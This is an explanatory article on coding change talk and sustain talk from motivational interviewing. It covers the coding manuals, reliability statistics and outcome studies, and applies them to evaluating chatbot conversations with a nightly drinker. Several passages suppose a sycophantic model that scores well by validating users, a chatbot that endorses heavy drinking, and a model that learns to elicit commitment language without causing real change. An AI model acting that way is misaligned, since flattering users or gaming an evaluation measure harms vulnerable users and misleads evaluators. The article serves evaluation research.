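# Coding change talk and sustain talk to evaluate conversational AI

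## Change talk, sustain talk and the schemes for coding them

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a style of counselling for people who have mixed feelings about changing a behaviour such as drinking, smoking or overeating. The psychologist William R. Miller first described it in 1983, and he and Stephen Rollnick set it out in a 1991 textbook. An MI counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for change. To study how MI works, researchers record sessions, divide the speech into small units and label each one. *Change talk* is what a client says in favour of changing, and *sustain talk* is what the client says in favour of carrying on as before. Researchers can apply the same labels to a conversation between a person and a chatbot, which might help answer the newer question of whether a model strengthens or weakens a user's commitment to something harmful.

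### Coding one message

Suppose a user who drinks every night types this to a chatbot: "I should cut down, my liver results are bad, but it's the only thing that gets me to sleep." A coder first splits the message into *utterances*, which are complete thoughts, regardless of punctuation. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, requires coders to treat each statement for or against change as a separate utterance, even when several share a sentence, so this message contains three.

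Coders mark "I should cut down" as a reason to change (R+), because *Revision for Client Language Coding* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) classes "ought" and "should" statements as reasons. "My liver results are bad" is also R+, and closely resembles one of the paper's examples, "My liver's busted, so I have no choice." A test result reported on its own would be neutral, but here the remark about cutting down links it to drinking.

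"It's the only thing that gets me to sleep" favours continued drinking, so its sign is minus, but it could be coded as a need or a reason. Houck and colleagues code a very similar statement, from a client who has to have it to get to sleep at night, as need (N−). Miller and colleagues restrict need to statements with some form of "need" or "must", which would make the drinker's remark a reason (R−). Yet their own examples of need include a smoker for whom cigarettes are "the only thing keeping me going". Both manuals make reason the default when a coder cannot decide, so the message is coded R+, R+, R−.

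MI researchers call this mixture *ambivalence* and consider it normal for people who are thinking about change. *Tool for Measuring Change Talk and Sustain Talk* (Lanier, Bean and Arnold, 2024) has coaches highlight change talk in green and sustain talk in yellow on a transcript, and treats equal amounts of the two as ambivalence.

How a message is split can change how it is coded. If the person splitting the text leaves several thoughts in one unit, Houck and colleagues instruct the coder to label only the last complete one. In their example, a client who wants to change, needs to change and lacks confidence about doing it receives a single minus code, for ability. Under that rule, the drinker's message, left unsplit, counts only as sustain talk. If the user had typed the part about sleep first and the liver results last, it would count only as change talk.

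These signs have meaning only once someone has chosen the *target behaviour*. Houck and colleagues require both a behaviour and a direction, such as stopping smoking or eating more vegetables, and they normally leave the choice to the head of the research project. Miller and colleagues list targets including abstaining from alcohol, vaccinating one's children and wearing a motorcycle helmet. If the target is "drink less", the message above contains two utterances of change talk and one of sustain talk. All three would be neutral if the target were "take more exercise", and every sign would reverse if it were "keep drinking".

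The codes presuppose an agreed direction of change and don't help decide whether that direction is good. This question seldom comes up in a clinic, because the client has come about their drinking or a court has sent them. Chatbot users often bring decisions with no agreed direction, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage. A coder could still choose a direction and count statements for it, but the total would then measure movement towards the coder's preference. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) cautions that a session without a specific change goal may be unsuitable for scoring. Nightly drinking with bad liver results is an easy case, because the user names the direction in the first four words.

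### The subtypes

Within change talk and sustain talk, researchers sort client statements by the motive they express. Statements of desire, ability, reason and need are *preparatory* because they give grounds for acting without any commitment to act. Statements of commitment, activation and taking steps are *mobilising* because the speaker is moving towards action or has started. The *Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms* (Miller and Rollnick, 2012) places ability in the first group and activation in the second. Activation covers statements of readiness or willingness that stop short of a promise. Every subtype has a plus form and a minus form, shown here in words the nightly drinker might use.

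| Subtype | Towards change (+) | Away from change (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I want to stop drinking on weeknights." | "I love that first glass." |
| Ability | "I can stop if I put my mind to it." | "I just can't stop." |
| Reason | "The hangovers are ruining my mornings." | "It takes the edge off the day." |
| Need | "I need to stop." | "I need a drink in the evening." |
| Commitment | "I'm going to stop on Monday." | "I'm going to keep my nightcap." |
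| Activation | "I'm ready to try a dry week." | "I'm not willing to give it up." |
| Taking steps | "I poured the gin away last night so I wouldn't drink it." | "I gave up on my dry month yesterday." |
| Other | "My drinking is out of hand." | "It's not as if I'm an alcoholic." |

The last row is a catch-all for statements in which the person admits or plays down a problem, and for hypotheticals, such as what they would do on a desert island without cigarettes.

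Coders keep the subtypes apart because they may not be equally informative. Amrhein, Miller and colleagues (2003), in *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes*, found that the strength of commitment statements predicted later drug use better than the strength of preparatory statements did. But the subtypes can be hard to tell apart, and the choice between them sometimes determines whether a statement counts as change talk or sustain talk. Houck and colleagues treat "I need help; I can't do this on my own" as a statement of low ability, which is sustain talk. Yet they treat a client's statement that they "really must get help" in order to stop as a need to change, which is change talk. Someone testing a chatbot would probably be glad to see a user ask for help, but a few words could determine whether the request raises or lowers the user's score.

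The time limits for coding are also imprecise. Coders ignore the distant past, so a user's story about being eager to quit three years ago is neutral. An action counts as *taking steps* only if it is recent, and Houck and colleagues put the limit at about a month in one passage and a week in another.

### From "resistance" to "sustain talk"

Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), recall that the early accounts included a client's arguments against change, later called sustain talk, under "resistance". Addiction counsellors at the time commonly confronted clients who made such arguments. Miller advised responding with empathy because he thought pushing back only led clients to defend the status quo further.

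In a 1993 trial, Miller's own group found that resistance varied with the counsellor's style, which made it hard to describe as a trait of the client and made "resistance" look like a poor name. The group randomly assigned problem drinkers to one of two styles of feedback from the same counsellors. In one style, the counsellors tried to persuade clients and confronted resistance as it arose. In the other, they listened, reflected and drew out the client's own concerns. Clients in the listening condition voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance.

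Amrhein, Miller, Moyers and Rollnick agreed on a common vocabulary for client language in 2005. The 2008 coding manual adopted it, using "sustain talk" for statements against change. Some manuals keep an older synonym, "counter-change talk". By the third edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick had dropped the word "resistance" because it tended to imply that the client was at fault.

The new term also separated arguments for carrying on from friction with the counsellor, which the old term had combined. Houck and colleagues code a client who answers a question about drinking with "It's absolutely none of your business" as neutral, because the client has said nothing for or against the drinking. A cheerful "I love the way beer makes me feel" would be sustain talk. In chat logs, a count of sustain talk therefore doesn't measure how annoyed the user is with the model, and a warm conversation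 can contain a lot of it.

### What coders record under each scheme

MISC 2.5, the scheme Houck and colleagues describe, covers both counsellor and client and uses three passes through a recording. On the first, a coder listens without stopping and gives seven ratings from 1 to 5. Six are for the counsellor, on qualities such as empathy and collaboration, and one is for how deeply the client explored personal matters. On the second, someone splits the speech into utterances. On the third, a coder, who should generally be a different person, gives each utterance exactly one label. The labels stay in order, so an analyst can later examine what clients tended to say right after a particular kind of counsellor remark.

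The counsellor side has 17 basic categories, or 19 when coders split giving advice and raising a concern by whether the counsellor had permission. The client side has seven categories, each coded plus or minus, and a neutral one, which makes 15 labels. Activation is not among them. The developers of AutoMISC, a program that codes transcripts, count 19 counsellor codes and 17 client codes. Adding a plus and a minus code for activation would account for the two extra client codes.

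From the counsellor labels researchers compute two totals. *MI-consistent* behaviours are those that the method prescribes: affirming, supporting, stressing the client's freedom to choose, asking open questions, reflecting back what the client said, and giving advice or voicing concern with permission. *MI-inconsistent* behaviours are confronting, ordering, warning, and advising or voicing concern without permission. Here are some replies a chatbot might give to the nightly drinker:

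- "Your liver results have worried you" is a reflection with a plus sign, because it returns the user's case for change.
- "You can't picture falling asleep without it" is a reflection with a minus sign.
- "You need to stop drinking" is an order, and MI-inconsistent.
- "I can see why you'd want a drink after a day like that" is support, and MI-consistent.

The support code is awkward for anyone testing language models because it has no sign. Houck and colleagues define support as sympathetic, understanding or agreeing comment, so siding with the client's wish to drink would add to the MI-consistent total just as sympathy over the liver results would. Reflections also add to the total whatever their sign. Contradicting a client counts as confrontation even when it is kind, as in their example of a counsellor who tells a self-described awful mother that she is a great one. A model prone to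 *sycophancy*, agreeing with or validating users regardless of merit, could therefore score well on this total. An analyst can recover some of the missing information by separating reflections by sign, but can't do the same for support because the code doesn't record one.

Moyers and others developed the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) as a shorter alternative to MISC because MISC took so much time. Coders listen to a random 20-minute segment, usually once, and score only the clinician, using four overall ratings and a set of tallies. The current version is MITI 4. Moyers and colleagues ask coders not to mark a clinician down when the client doesn't respond to good efforts to draw out change talk. This is fair to clinicians, but it means that a high MITI score gives no information about what the client said.

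Coders using the Client Language EAsy Rating (CLEAR) tally the client's speech and ignore the counsellor's. Glynn and Moyers (2012), in *Manual for the Client Language EAsy Rating (CLEAR) Coding System*, reduce the client codes to change talk and counter-change talk. Coders learn the subtypes so they can recognise them, but do not record which one they heard. They also do not record neutral speech or the order of events, so a CLEAR tally for a whole conversation cannot show which reply came before which piece of counter-change talk. The advantage of CLEAR is that coders need little training. Glynn and Moyers trained undergraduate volunteers and expect a novice to need about 5 hours of instruction and 15 of practice.

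Coding schemes have come to record less about how strongly clients speak. In 2008, Miller and colleagues reduced the strength rating to high, medium and low, and made it optional because coders agreed poorly on it. Houck and colleagues then dropped strength ratings for client talk from MISC 2.5, so "I guess I'd like to smoke less" and "I want to get off drugs for good" count the same.

The meaning of plus and minus signs can also differ between schemes. In the *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*, Martin, Moyers and colleagues merged an early MISC with Amrhein's commitment coding. Their coders give a plus to counsellor questions that invite the client to speak well of the target behaviour, such as asking what someone likes about smoking crack, whereas MISC 2.5 coders give a plus to reflections that favour change. Anyone pooling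 data from the two has to reverse one set of signs first.

All of these manuals assume speech. Miller and colleagues rule out coding from a transcript alone because it loses tone, inflection and pace, and Martin and colleagues have coders listen while they read. Typed chat has no recording. The text is a complete record of the words, so there are no transcription errors, but coders have to guess at sarcasm or hesitation that they would have heard in a voice.

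### When the client only agrees

If the chatbot writes, "So you'd like to cut down for the sake of your health," and the user types "yeah", has the user produced change talk?

Glynn and Moyers code a client's agreement with a therapist's statement as the kind of talk the therapist offered, whether change talk or counter-change talk. An "uh huh" that merely shows the client is following gets no code. In one of their sample dialogues, a therapist tells a student who is in counselling after drinking in a dormitory that the punishment seems out of proportion to the crime. They code the student's reply, "Exactly!", as counter-change talk. Houck and colleagues treat such agreement similarly and call it "borrowed" change talk. Miller and colleagues accept a one-word answer if the coder judges it a genuine response. For example, when a therapist asks "Don't you ever wish things were different?" and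 the client says yes, the coder records a desire to change.

Under Amrhein's stricter rules, a bare "yeah" did not count, and the client had to put the motive into words.

The choice of rule can change the score considerably. Suppose the nightly drinker volunteers two statements for cutting down and four for carrying on, so that one third of the user's own talk about change favours it. The model then makes six leading statements in favour of cutting down, and the user answers each with "yeah". The share stays at one third under the strict rule but rises to eight out of twelve, or two thirds, under the lenient one. The user has given no new reasons, so the lenient score partly measures the model's persistence.

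The strict rule can also miss relevant statements. If the model writes that anyone with such a stressful job has earned a drink, and the user answers "exactly", the user has accepted a justification that the model supplied. A coder who discards bare assent will miss this, even though it is very close to the harm an evaluator would be looking for. Neither rule suits every purpose, but a workable compromise is to label borrowed statements separately and report the totals with and without them.

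Assent is also harder to interpret in text. Coders rely partly on how a spoken "yeah" sounds to tell whether it means "I agree" or "go on." A typed "yeah" takes up a whole turn, so it is less likely to mean only "go on," but the person may still have typed it out of politeness or haste.

Leading questions also affect how longer answers are coded. Miller and colleagues give the example of a client who says "I want my children back". The statement is neutral if the therapist has asked why the client is there, but it is a reason to change if the therapist has asked why the client would want to quit cocaine. This is sensible because the question links the answer to the target behaviour. But it also means that a model that keeps asking about the target will elicit more codable talk, both change talk and sustain talk, than one that lets the conversation wander.

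### Percentages and agreement

The usual summary of a client's talk is *percent change talk*. Houck and colleagues and Glynn and Moyers define it in the same way:

percent change talk = change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk)

The drinker's message scores 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Some researchers divide by all client utterances, including neutral ones, and the results are not comparable. A conversation with 6 utterances of change talk, 4 of sustain talk and 30 neutral ones scores 60% if the neutral ones are left out and 15% if they are included. If the user then chats about football for ten more utterances, the first score stays at 60% but the second drops to 12%, even though the user's views on drinking haven't changed.

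Leaving out neutral talk has drawbacks too. The percentage is 67% whether two of three statements are change talk or forty of sixty, and it is undefined when the user never talks about the target behaviour. Repetition also affects it, because Houck and colleagues give four separate codes to a client who says in four different ways that they cannot quit. A talkative user in a low mood can therefore lower the percentage quickly.

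Before trusting any of these numbers, a reader needs to know whether two coders would have produced the same labels. Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, because some matches would happen by luck. *Kappa* corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each decide which of the same 100 user utterances are change talk. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60. Of the remaining 20, each coder says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 of the 100, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder said yes 30% of the time. Two people labeling at random at that rate would both say yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the utterances and both say no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement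 is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Rare codes show why the correction is needed. Suppose each coder finds 5 commitment statements among the 100 utterances, but only one statement is on both lists. They still agree on 92 utterances: that one and the 91 that neither coded as commitment. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about 0.16.

The two coders in this example also recorded the same total, five commitment statements each, so a check that compared only their session tallies would find nothing wrong. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* examined this problem in MI sessions from five randomised trials on alcohol and drug use. Coders generally agreed more on session tallies than on individual utterances, and the researchers concluded that the usual way of reporting MISC reliability may be biased. Glynn and Moyers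 recommend checking tallies with the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely coders' totals match across sessions, and they consider a coder ready at about 0.60. That may be enough for comparing whole conversations, but an evaluator who wants to know what users say right after a sycophantic reply needs coders to agree on individual utterances.

When software does the coding, researchers compare its labels with human ones and often report *macro F1*. For each code they work out precision, the share of the program's uses of that code that were right, and recall, the share of true cases that the program found. F1 combines the two:

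F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. If 80 of 100 utterances are neutral, 15 are change talk and 5 are sustain talk, a program that labels everything neutral has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for neutral and 0 for each of the other two codes, so its macro F1 is 0.30.

Both statistics measure how well one set of labels matches another. Two coders who follow the lenient rule on assent can reach an excellent kappa while counting the model's words as the user's. A program trained on their labels would make the same error.

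### Talk, replies and later behaviour

An evaluator of the nightly drinker's conversations could measure three things. The first is the user's talk, coded from the user's messages with CLEAR or the client half of MISC. The second is the quality of the model's replies, scored with MITI or the counsellor half of MISC. The third is the user's later behaviour, measured for example by the number of nights without a drink in the next month or by the next liver test. No coding scheme measures later behaviour, so someone has to follow up with the user to ask or test.

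MI researchers' *technical hypothesis*, as Miller and Rose state it, is that skilful use of the method raises clients' change talk and lowers their sustain talk, which in turn predicts a change in behaviour. Each link is an empirical claim that can fail separately. A model might reflect and affirm correctly while the user keeps defending the nightcap. Late at night, a user might promise to stop drinking just to end the conversation. In the 1993 trial, clients who voiced more resistance drank more at 6, 12 and 24 months, but the researchers found no significant relationship between the amount of change talk and later drinking.

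Miller and Rose are unsure that change talk itself causes change. They remark that chanting "I will change" a hundred times seems unlikely to bring change about. They think it plausible that a good session sets off some private shift, such as a decision or a readiness, and that commitment language is an outward signal of it. If they are right, a chatbot tuned to bring out change talk could learn to elicit that language from users without causing the shift, and its transcripts would still look excellent.

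Coding a single chat can show that a user's talk moved towards change, but not whether the model caused the shift. A user who arrives with bad liver results has already begun to argue with themselves about their drinking, and their talk may move towards change during any conversation, or without one. Attributing the shift to the model requires a comparison, such as the one in the 1993 trial, which randomly assigned drinkers to different styles of counselling.

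## The 2003 study of commitment language in 84 drug users

Much of the interest in how firmly clients speak goes back to the 2003 study by Amrhein and colleagues. Earlier researchers had mostly counted statements for and against change, with uneven results. Paul Amrhein, a psycholinguist, approached client talk as a matter of social commitments. Saying "I will" creates an obligation to the listener that saying "I'd like to" does not. His group therefore expected commitment statements to be especially informative, and they rated each statement's strength as well as its type.

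### From videotape to numbers

The 84 clients came from a randomised trial, *Motivational interviewing in drug abuse services* (2003). Its researchers recruited 208 people entering public agencies for treatment of drug problems, 152 as outpatients and 56 as inpatients. They randomly assigned each person to the usual treatment alone or with a single MI session, which counsellors delivered using a manual. At intake and 3, 6, 9 and 12 months later, the researchers asked clients about their drug use, tested their urine and questioned people close to them.

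Amrhein and colleagues analysed one videotaped session per client. Two coders, who did not know the clients' outcomes, sorted what clients said into six categories: commitment, desire, ability, need, readiness and reasons. They also rated the strength of these statements from −5 (strongly towards continued drug use) to +5 (strongly towards change). For commitment statements, this rating is called *commitment strength*. If the nightly drinker said "I swear I'm finished with it", the rating would be near +5. "I suppose I'll try to cut down" would be nearer +1, and "I'm never giving it up" would be close to −5.

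The coders agreed well. Kappa was 0.80 for the category of an utterance, and their strength ratings correlated at 0.83. But a correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If one coder always rated a point higher than the other, the correlation would be 1, even though one would give a positive rating to some statements that the other rated zero. Other teams have also found strength harder to rate.

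Finally, the researchers cut each session into tenths and followed commitment strength from one tenth to the next.

### Who stopped using drugs

To compare talk with behaviour, Amrhein and colleagues calculated the proportion of days on which each client was abstinent, at intake and over the follow-up year. They then used cluster analysis, a statistical procedure that groups people with similar figures, and found three patterns:

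- *Maintainers* had a high rate of abstinence at intake and kept it up.
- *Changers* had a low rate at intake and a high one at follow-up.
- *Strugglers* also had a low rate at intake, and reached only a low to moderate one afterwards.

Nine further clients formed a group of their own because their reports of drug use clashed with their urine tests.

The most useful comparison is between changers and strugglers. Maintainers were already mostly abstinent when they met the counsellor, so their firm commitment language could simply describe what they were already doing. Changers and strugglers were both using drugs on many days when they arrived, but only the changers largely stopped.

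The groups differed in commitment strength, but not in how often clients made each kind of statement. The difference was clearest in the last tenth of the session, when the client was considering a plan for change and obstacles to it came up. Commitment strength while clients evaluated the plan also predicted how many days they were abstinent during follow-up.

The timing makes some sense because, early in a session, a client can agree that quitting would be a good idea without thinking about what it would involve. Making a plan means thinking about the friend who supplies the drugs or the empty Friday night, so a client who still says "I will" after that has had a chance to back out.

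### Why an average can hide the ending

Consider two invented clients who each make one commitment statement in every tenth of a session. The table shows the strength of each statement.

| Tenth of session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Client B | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −2 |

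Both clients make ten statements, eight of them towards change, so percent change talk is 80% for each. The statements' average strength is also the same, at +1.2, but client A ends the session at +3 and client B at −2. Amrhein's result suggests that client A has the better prospects, a difference that the totals don't show. The *motivation slope* that some chatbot researchers use, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the ratings, would differ between the two clients.

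Martin, Christopher and colleagues (2011), in *The Structure of Client Language and Drinking Outcomes in Project MATCH*, point out that Amrhein's group combined statements for and against change when they counted commitment statements. A client who promised nine times to quit and once to carry on had the same count as one who did the reverse, so it isn't surprising that the count failed to separate people who stopped from people who did not. The 2003 study therefore gives little reason to think that separate counts of change talk and sustain talk are useless, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they are.

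The analysis by tenths would also be difficult to apply to chatbot conversations because they don't follow a shared order. Amrhein's counsellors all used the same manual, so the last tenth of each session covered roughly the same material. A chatbot user may discuss drinking for twenty messages and then ask for a pasta recipe, or leave before any plan comes up. An evaluator would probably do better to find the point at which the user considers a concrete plan and rate commitment there.

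### The nine clients whose reports did not match their tests

Amrhein and colleagues describe the nine clients with conflicting reports as dishonest. These clients hid drug use on a checklist, but their commitment strength in the MI session resembled that of the strugglers.

This could mean that commitment is harder to fake in conversation than on a form, because a client can tick a box without elaborating, while a counsellor's questions about the plan can bring out doubts. Or these clients may never have tried to fake anything in the session and only felt pressure to look good when they filled in the checklist. With only nine people in this group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between them and the strugglers, so the resemblance is only a hint.

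The hint is even weaker for typed conversations, because a user who wants to please a chatbot or get past its questions has time to compose a convincing reply.

### Prediction and cause

The parent trial's researchers found that the MI session had no effect on drug use. Abstinence rose substantially whether or not clients received it. So commitment strength predicted who would stop using drugs, even though the session that elicited the commitment made no difference on average.

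One explanation is that clients arrived with different degrees of resolve and the session only gave them a chance to express it. Another is that the session helped some clients and set others back, for example by pressing them to make a plan before they were ready, and the effects cancelled out. Researchers cannot tell from the tapes which explanation is right, because clients in the comparison group had no MI session, so there is none of their commitment language to code. Similarly, if a chatbot's users make firm promises and then drink less, it is unclear whether the conversations strengthened their resolve or only let them express it.

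Drawing on the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, Miller and Rollnick had proposed that people who hear themselves argue for change conclude that they must believe in it, and so become more motivated. Amrhein and colleagues found that how strongly clients expressed desire, ability, need and reasons predicted how strongly they expressed commitment, which predicted abstinence better than those four did. They took this to suggest that the other motives influence behaviour through commitment. But the same correlations would appear if commitment statements only reflected a private decision, which Miller and Rose think plausible.

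The comparison is also of limited use for prediction because the researchers grouped clients by outcome and then looked back at how each group had talked. Suppose, using invented figures, that 16 of 20 changers (80%) and 24 of 60 strugglers (40%) sounded firmly committed at the end. Only 16 of the 40 clients who sounded firmly committed would have changed, so predicting change from firm commitment would be wrong more often than right. Amrhein and colleagues did also predict abstinence directly from commitment strength, but in the same clients whose sessions had shown them where the groups differed. A fairer test would fix the measure in advance and apply it to new people.

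Some of the differences could also be due to chance. Measuring six categories by frequency and strength in ten segments allows 120 comparisons, and if none of the differences were real, about six would still pass the usual 5% threshold. The researchers were already interested in commitment, which makes their main result less likely to be a fluke. Their prior interest is less reassuring about the finding for the last tenth of the session, because one or two utterances can determine the score of such a short segment.

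The outcome measure also has gaps. Urine tests detect most drugs for only a few days after use, so between the three-monthly visits the researchers relied largely on reports from clients and people close to them. Tests contradicted the reports of nine clients, and may have missed unreported drug use by others because of when they were tested. Each client had only one session, so the researchers could not check whether someone who ended one session with firm commitment would do so again in the next.

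### Later attempts to find the same pattern

In the closest early follow-up, *Strength of commitment language in motivational interviewing and gambling outcomes*, Hodgins, Ching and McEwen (2009) transcribed 40 interviews with pathological gamblers and rated the content and strength of what the gamblers said. Those who expressed stronger commitment to change did better over the next 12 months than those who expressed weak commitment or none. Statements of desire, ability, need, reasons and readiness did not predict the outcome. Both results fit Amrhein's account. But the researchers had also expected commitment in the latter part of the interview to be the better predictor, and it was not.

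In *Cognition, Commitment Language, and Behavioral Change Among Cocaine-Dependent Patients*, Aharonovich, Amrhein and colleagues (2008) rated commitment at the beginning, middle and end of one session per patient, and the mean across those segments predicted reduced drug use. The patients were receiving cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, so the link between firm commitment and later behaviour may not be limited to MI. The result also shows that a session average can be informative, even though it would miss the difference between clients A and B. Researchers still use such averages; for example, the cannabis trial reported in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* divides the sum of the strength ratings by the number of commitment statements.

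Other teams found no significant link between commitment language and outcomes. Swan (2019), in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, coded 50 brief telephone interviews with disordered gamblers, slightly more than Hodgins and colleagues did. Commitment language did not significantly predict the gamblers' outcomes, though the balance between change talk and sustain talk came close to doing so.

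Baer and colleagues studied 54 homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and were not seeking treatment. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014) reports that commitment language was not associated with their later substance use. Statements about not wanting to change or being unable to change came up only about once every eight minutes, but they strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. An evaluator who searched a teenager's chat logs only for commitment language would miss these statements.

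The review by Gaume and colleagues also covers 97 brief interventions with emergency department patients, in which what patients said about their ability to change predicted their drinking a year later. Another analysis of the same recordings gave some support to the idea that how a conversation ends matters. Patients who leaned towards change at the end drank less afterwards, whatever they had said at the beginning. That analysis used the general direction of patients' talk and gave no special role to commitment.

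Martin and colleagues analyzed the largest of these samples, 118 first sessions from Project MATCH, a trial of treatments for alcohol problems. They reduced the clients' talk to six factors using factor analysis, which groups categories that tend to rise and fall together. The factor made up mainly of desire, reasons and need predicted more abstinent days 10 to 15 months after treatment, but the commitment factor did not. A factor that combined statements of ability and inability predicted fewer abstinent days, perhaps because clients who kept returning to whether they could change were unsure of themselves. None of the factors predicted how much clients drank on days when they drank.

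The split partly matches a difference in what the teams measured. Baer's and Martin's teams counted commitment statements, while Hodgins's and Aharonovich's rated their strength, as Amrhein had. But the emergency department researchers also rated strength and found no link between commitment and drinking. Definitions differed too. Martin and colleagues note that many statements Amrhein's coders would have called commitments count as reasons in their own scheme, so part of Amrhein's effect may have appeared under "reasons" in their study.

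The individual studies sampled 40 to 118 people and almost all used different measures, so their results cannot show whether commitment deserves special weight. Pooled estimates are a better guide. For a chatbot evaluation, it is safer to rate the strength of utterances where coders can agree on it, keep the utterances in order, and code every subtype, including the plain "I can't".

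## What pooled studies show about client talk and later behaviour

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate and gives precise studies more weight, so an odd result from a small study affects the estimate less. Molly Magill, an addiction researcher at Brown University, has led three that test the technical hypothesis. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing: A Meta-Analysis of MI's Key Causal Model* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 studies with 1,004 participants. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of them drinkers or drug users who had not sought treatment. The third analysis covers the subtypes of client talk.

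The table shows the correlations from the first two. In the last three rows, a positive number means more drinking, drug use or other harmful behaviour at follow-up. The 2014 team scored outcomes the other way round, so the table reverses their signs. "N.s." means not statistically significant.

| Link | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent behaviour and change talk | .26 | .55 |
| MI-consistent behaviour and sustain talk | .10 (n.s.) | .40 |
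| MI-inconsistent behaviour and change talk | −.17 | .06 (n.s.) |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and sustain talk | .07 | .16 |
| Share of counsellor behaviour that is MI-consistent, and percent change talk | – | .11 |
| Share of reflections that are complex, and percent change talk | – | .05 |
| Ratio of reflections to questions, and percent change talk | – | .03 (n.s.) |
| Change talk and harmful behaviour | −.06 (n.s.) | about 0 (n.s.) |
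| Sustain talk and harmful behaviour | .24 | .19 |
| Balance of change talk and sustain talk, and harmful behaviour | −.12 | −.16 |

Clients who argued more for carrying on as they were (sustain talk) did worse afterwards, but more change talk did not predict better outcomes. The sustain talk finding was consistent across studies. Of the 24 estimates in the 2018 meta-analysis, 22 pointed towards worse outcomes, one was zero, and the only one that pointed towards better outcomes came from a sample of 22 people.

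The 2018 team also tested whether clients did better when coders rated their counsellors as more empathic. The correlation was .04 in size and not significant. Nearly all the counsellors were well trained and working in clinical trials, and their empathy ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect.

### How much a correlation of .19 explains

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. The square of .19 is 0.036, so sustain talk accounts for under 4% of the variation in clients' later behaviour.

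If sustain talk and later behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 clients in the half with more sustain talk will also be in the worse half for later behaviour, compared with 44 of every 100 in the half with less. Using sustain talk to guess who will do badly would therefore be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This link is far too weak for judging an individual chatbot user. It could still matter when comparing thousands of conversations with two versions of a model, provided that it holds for chatbots too.

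The balance of change talk and sustain talk, measured as percent change talk, also predicted outcomes, and Magill and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat client language as a balance. This is weaker evidence for the value of change talk than it seems, because the percentage falls whenever sustain talk rises and so would predict outcomes even if change talk carried no information. Its correlation with later behaviour was also slightly smaller than that of sustain talk alone. An evaluator who reports only the percentage could therefore be leaving out the more informative measure, sustain talk.

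The 2014 figure for the balance is not quite comparable, because four of the six studies it pools, including the 2003 study of drug users, used average commitment strength.

Romano and Peters partly disagree. In *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2014), they reviewed 37 studies without pooling them and concluded that client language in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. However, they relied on published results, and researchers may leave out null findings. The 2018 team reduced this problem by asking for the underlying data, which they received for 34 of their 36 samples. A meta-analysis of 19 studies by Pace and colleagues (2017) also found a significant result for sustain talk and none for change talk, as Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) report in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*.

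These analyses share many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For example, Magill's first two analyses both include the Project MATCH drinkers and the gamblers Hodgins studied.

### Why change talk might not predict change

Magill and colleagues suggest in their paper on subtypes that some clients say what they think the counsellor wants to hear. Miller and Rollnick call this "dubious change talk", and allow that it can also be wishful thinking. Sustain talk is probably less affected by this problem, since a client gains little by telling an alcohol counsellor how much they enjoy drinking.

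If this explanation is right, the asymmetry depends on whether the counsellor favours change. If a chatbot tells a user that drinking a bottle of wine every night is a reasonable way to unwind, the polite answer is to agree, so some of the user's sustain talk will be as unreliable as change talk in a clinic. Sustain talk that a user volunteers against the model's advice may be a better warning sign than sustain talk that agrees with it.

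Another possible explanation is that counts don't measure how strongly clients express change talk. Magill and colleagues cite a study of young Swiss men in which the strength of change talk, but not its frequency, was associated with less drinking later.

### Subtypes

The third analysis used 13 studies with 1,556 participants, taken from the data collected for the 2018 paper. For each of seven subtypes, Magill and colleagues measured how later addictive behaviour correlated with the amount of change talk, the amount of sustain talk and the percentage of change talk.

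The overall figures in this sample were similar to the earlier ones, at .03 for change talk (not significant), .20 for sustain talk and −.17 for percent change talk. Four subtypes of sustain talk (reasons, desire, ability and the catch-all "other") predicted worse outcomes, with correlations from .06 for ability to .16 for reasons. Need, commitment and taking steps did not predict worse outcomes. Percent change talk predicted better outcomes only for reasons (−.09) and "other" (−.11).

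The only subtype of change talk with a significant result was "other", which was associated with slightly *more* addictive behaviour (.07). This category includes remarks such as saying one could quit on a desert island, which may imply that one can't quit here. But the result disappeared when the researchers removed any one of several studies, so it may be noise. The result for statements of inability was almost as fragile.

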